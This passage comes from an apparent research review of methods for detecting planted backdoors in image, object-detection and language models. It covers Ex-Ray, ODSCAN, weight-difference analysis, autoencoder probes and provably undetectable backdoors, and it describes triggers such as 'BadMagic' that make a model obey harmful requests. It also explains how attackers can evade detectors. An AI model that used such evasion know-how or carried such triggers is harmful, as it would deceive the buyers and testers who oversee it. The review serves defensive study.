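Ex-Ray fails when an attacker plants a trigger made of the features that separate the two classes. In one poisoned model, the main difference between two traffic signs was that one had a red border and the other a white one. The planted trigger was a red polygon, so Ex-Ray classified it as a natural trigger and labelled the model clean. An attacker who knows about Ex-Ray could choose such a trigger deliberately.

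Some planted triggers made of natural features don't cause this problem. Liu and colleagues also tested CIFAR-10 models with a planted trigger that combined a car and an aeroplane and made the model answer "bird". Cars have little to do with what distinguishes birds from other classes, so Ex-Ray classified the trigger as planted. It kept all five poisoned models flagged and reduced ABS's false alarms from all 20 clean models to four.

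The opposite mistake occurs when two classes are almost identical. Nearly any small patch may then flip the answer, including one that resembles neither class. Ex-Ray finds little overlap between that patch and the classes, so it wrongly treats the patch as a planted trigger.

Ex-Ray's result also depends on the tester's sample pictures. The experiment by Khaddaj and colleagues used pictures of cats in computer-generated hats. If the tester's clean pictures show cats without hats, a hat is not part of the measured difference between cats and dogs, and Ex-Ray will probably classify it as planted. If many of the cats wear hats, Ex-Ray will probably classify the same trigger as natural. Comparing a trigger with sample data therefore gives only indirect evidence of what somebody did to the model.

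### Success rate and confidence together

ODSCAN, another detector from the Purdue team, examines object detectors, which are models that draw a box around each object in a picture and give it a class and a confidence score. It searches for a patch that makes the model assign the wrong class to an object. The patch's success rate alone cannot show whether it was planted. Reese and colleagues report that patches for naturally trained object detectors can succeed more than 50% of the time. The search often recovers only a rough copy of a planted trigger, and that copy may succeed just 50–70% of the time.

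ODSCAN therefore also checks the model's confidence in the boxes the patch has changed. Suppose two patches each work on 60% of pictures, but the model gives the wrong class a confidence of 0.95 with the first and 0.55 with the second. The first patch is more likely to be planted, presumably because the attacker trained the model to give that answer. On 594 models from two TrojAI rounds, ODSCAN averaged 94% accuracy, compared with 61% for detectors adapted from image classification. That figure covers the whole program, so it does not show how much the confidence check contributed.

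The rule treats a trigger's strength as a sign of its origin, so it would misclassify a strong natural trigger as planted and a weak planted one as natural. ODSCAN's accuracy also depends on the kind of attack. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) tested it on what the paper calls scene-level attacks, and its accuracy was exactly 50% in every setting. On 360 further models, its average AUC was 0.58, compared with 0.87 for the paper's own detector.

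### Comparison with the original model

Many suppliers fine-tune a public model, and a buyer can often download the original. If a suspicious string works equally well on the original, the fine-tuning did not create it. If it works only on the fine-tuned version, the supplier may have planted it, or the fine-tuning data may have contained an accidental shortcut. The comparison assumes the original has no planted trigger.

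Subtracting the original model's weights from those of the model being tested can make weight analysis more accurate, because it removes what the two models share. In TrojAI, one team trained a simple classifier to recognise poisoned models from their weights, with and without subtracting a reference model's weights.

| Round and task | AUC without subtraction | AUC with subtraction |
|---|---|---|
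| 10, object detection | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 11, image classification | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 13, object detection | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| 14, reinforcement learning | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15, question answering | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 16, reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Subtraction helped in three rounds and made no difference in two. In Round 13, the classifier did little better than guessing either way.

Subtraction leaves in every effect of fine-tuning, most of them harmless. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* scores each token by how strongly the weight changes in a language model act on it. The token rankings for two unrelated clean fine-tunes of one model had a correlation of 0.78, so a high score mostly reflected the original model. The study then compared each token's score with its scores in several clean fine-tunes. With this correction, the top-ranked token was part of the planted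 phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models.

The same study tested a related detector on six clean models. It flagged two at first, but none after the study rescaled each model's weight changes to a typical size. Six models are too few to show that false alarms are rare, since a detector that flagged 30% of clean models would still flag none of the six about 12% of the time. An attacker can also evade the method that identifies the trigger. When the study penalised its own measure during poisoning, the method no longer found the trigger, but the backdoor still worked every time.

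Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, planted five backdoors in copies of Qwen3.5-4B, including one that made the model bring up whales and one that made it obey harmful requests containing the word "BadMagic". As a stricter control, they also trained a model for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. A sign of tampering should appear in the poisoned model but not in the control.

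Petrowitsch and colleagues' best method translates the main directions of the weight changes into words. In 11 of 12 tests, its first ten words included one related to the planted behaviour. For the whale backdoor, "whale" came first, and no method ranked whale words highly in the control. The result for "BadMagic" was less clear. The method found words such as "sorry" and "illegal", but these ranked just as highly in the control when the models were trained with a common form of fine-tuning that uses less compute. The words reflected a change in how the model refused requests, not a trigger that could switch its refusals off.

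A separate method that searched for the trigger itself ranked a trigger word first or second for three of the five backdoors, but those words also ranked highly in the controls. A model learns to recognise a word that appears often in its fine-tuning data, whatever answer follows. To find out whether the word is a trigger, a tester has to add it to ordinary prompts and compare the answers with the original model's.

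### The control word in the TrojAI autoencoder study

Reese and colleagues looked for a planted trigger among a model's internal features. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features correspond to recognisable ideas, such as quantity or music. If planting a trigger creates a dedicated feature, a tester might be able to recognise a backdoor by it.

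The researchers compared a clean question-answering model with a poisoned one that answered "playfully" whenever that word appeared in the passage. They trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features for each of the 12 layers of both models. They then ran the models on Wikipedia passages containing "playfully", passages containing "talkative", and a random sample of passages.

Passages containing "playfully" may cover different subjects from a random sample, and the difference in subject alone could activate different features. To reduce this effect, the researchers recorded features only at neutral words, such as a year or the name of a city. They measured the overlap between two sets of passages as the number of features active in both, divided by the number active in at least one. If 60 features were active in both and 80 in at least one, the overlap would be 0.75.

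"Talkative" was a control for the remaining differences. It occurs about as often as "playfully" but had no behaviour attached to it. If the poisoned model had a feature for its trigger, "playfully" should have reduced the overlap with ordinary passages more in that model than in the clean one, and "talkative" should not have.

The overlap was lower in the poisoned model at several layers, but it was also lower when the researchers compared only harmless passages. The two models had separate autoencoders, and ordinary differences between the autoencoders could have lowered the overlap in every comparison. The researchers therefore could not conclude that the autoencoders had found a feature for the trojan. Without the control word, the result for "playfully" might have seemed to show such a feature. Reese and colleagues note that autoencoders may still be able to learn one, perhaps if their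 training uses what is known about the trojan.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Every test so far relies on the attacker leaving some trace. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, in three settings and under cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can avoid leaving one.

| Model | What the tester can examine | Problem that must be hard to solve |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | Its answers to queries | Forging a digital signature |
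| Classifier trained on random Fourier features | Everything, including the weights and training data | Certain problems about lattices |
| Network of random ReLU units with one hidden layer | Everything | Finding a sparse pattern hidden in random data |

A classifier of the second kind passes each input through a set of randomly chosen waves and learns only how to combine the results. The dishonest trainer uses the correct data and procedure but hides a key in the supposedly random numbers that define the waves. Nobody can efficiently tell these numbers from ones chosen at random.

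In the two settings where the tester can examine everything, the proof shows that any efficient detector, existing or future, is at most negligibly more likely to flag a backdoored model than a clean one. A detector that caught 90% of these backdoors would also flag about 90% of clean models.

According to *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Choudhary and colleagues constructed backdoors that are computationally undetectable from the weights of pretrained image models, including vision transformers. Bogdanov and colleagues proved that, for one class of deep feedforward networks, even a tester with unlimited computing power cannot detect their backdoor.

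These attackers control the random numbers or the weights. An attacker who can only poison data has less freedom. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows this for backdoors that enter a model through the labels of its training examples. Such a backdoor works only if ordinary training can learn the rule that decides which inputs are triggers, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could learn it by running the same training.

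Kaneko tested whether a defender could reconstruct a backdoor's trigger rule in four language models with 7–9 billion parameters. When the rule depended on one secret position in the input, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together. When recovering the rule required solving a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance. Kaneko's proof covers reconstruction from labelled triggers, which a buyer who has only the finished model lacks. Kaneko does not claim that such a buyer could detect the backdoor.

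A buyer could instead require evidence of how the model was trained. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss ways for a supplier to prove that it ran an agreed procedure, using random numbers that the buyer provided or could check. Such a proof addresses the model's origin directly, but producing it takes considerably more computation than the training itself. It also does not cover cases where the buyer hires the supplier to design the training procedure.

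### Whether flagging a natural trigger is an error

If a detector flags a clean model because of a natural trigger, a competition counts the flag as a false alarm. The flag could also be considered correct, since Tao and colleagues hold that natural and planted backdoors "can be equally exploited".

1. Detectors exist to find triggers that an attacker could exploit.
2. An attacker can exploit a natural trigger.
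3. A flag is correct if the model contains what the detector exists to find.

It follows that flagging a clean model that has a natural trigger is correct. The reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise.

Some flagged models, but not all, have natural triggers that an attacker could exploit. Many of ABS's false alarms in Round 4 probably came from patches that worked only on the few sample pictures available, and a model flagged for such a patch may have no usable trigger. Natural triggers also tend to be weaker than planted ones of the same form, so calling them equally exploitable overstates the case.

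The main disagreement is over what detectors are for. TrojAI's detectors were meant to reveal tampering. Liu and colleagues take a similar view and compare backdoor detectors to virus scanners, which need a low rate of false warnings. They argue that nobody should use a model with a planted backdoor, but that people can still use one with a natural trigger if they are careful. They also think the developer of a model with a natural trigger should not be blamed for similarities between classes that any model would reflect.

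The remedies differ as well. A planted trigger calls for an investigation of the supplier, even if retraining removes it. For a natural trigger, Tao and colleagues recommend retraining the model to resist it, as a routine part of development. If a flag does not distinguish the two, a buyer could accuse an honest developer, or retrain a sabotaged model and keep using it.

Retraining may also work less well on natural triggers. Liu and colleagues gave five clean and five poisoned CIFAR-10 models the same amount of retraining, then measured the smallest trigger a search could find, since larger triggers are harder to exploit.

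| | Trigger size before | Trigger size after | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean models | 25.8 | 60.2 | 2.8 points |
| Poisoned models | 19 | 97 | 1.0 point |

The planted triggers were easier to remove and cost less accuracy. Liu and colleagues present this small experiment only as an initial result.

Competition labels record only a model's origin, and the organisers did not check each flagged clean model for an exploitable trigger. The scores therefore do not measure how often flagging a clean model would have been a useful security warning.

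Natural triggers are also common, which is a bigger problem for the argument. Tao and colleagues found at least one in each of the 56 models they examined. If any exploitable trigger justifies a flag, a program that flagged all 56 without examining them would have made no mistakes, and the buyer would have learned nothing from its warnings. Anyone making the argument therefore has to set a minimum trigger strength, such as a success rate of 80% on new inputs with a patch that covers less than 1% of the picture. Testers could then score a detector against that standard regardless of a trigger's origin.

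With such a standard, the argument supports the claim that a flagged model has a dangerous trigger, but not the claim that somebody poisoned the model, which is what a detector's probability of poisoning refers to. A detector could report the trigger's success rate on new inputs separately from any evidence of its origin. Liu and colleagues propose that developers release measurements of how similar a model's classes are, so that users know where to expect natural triggers.
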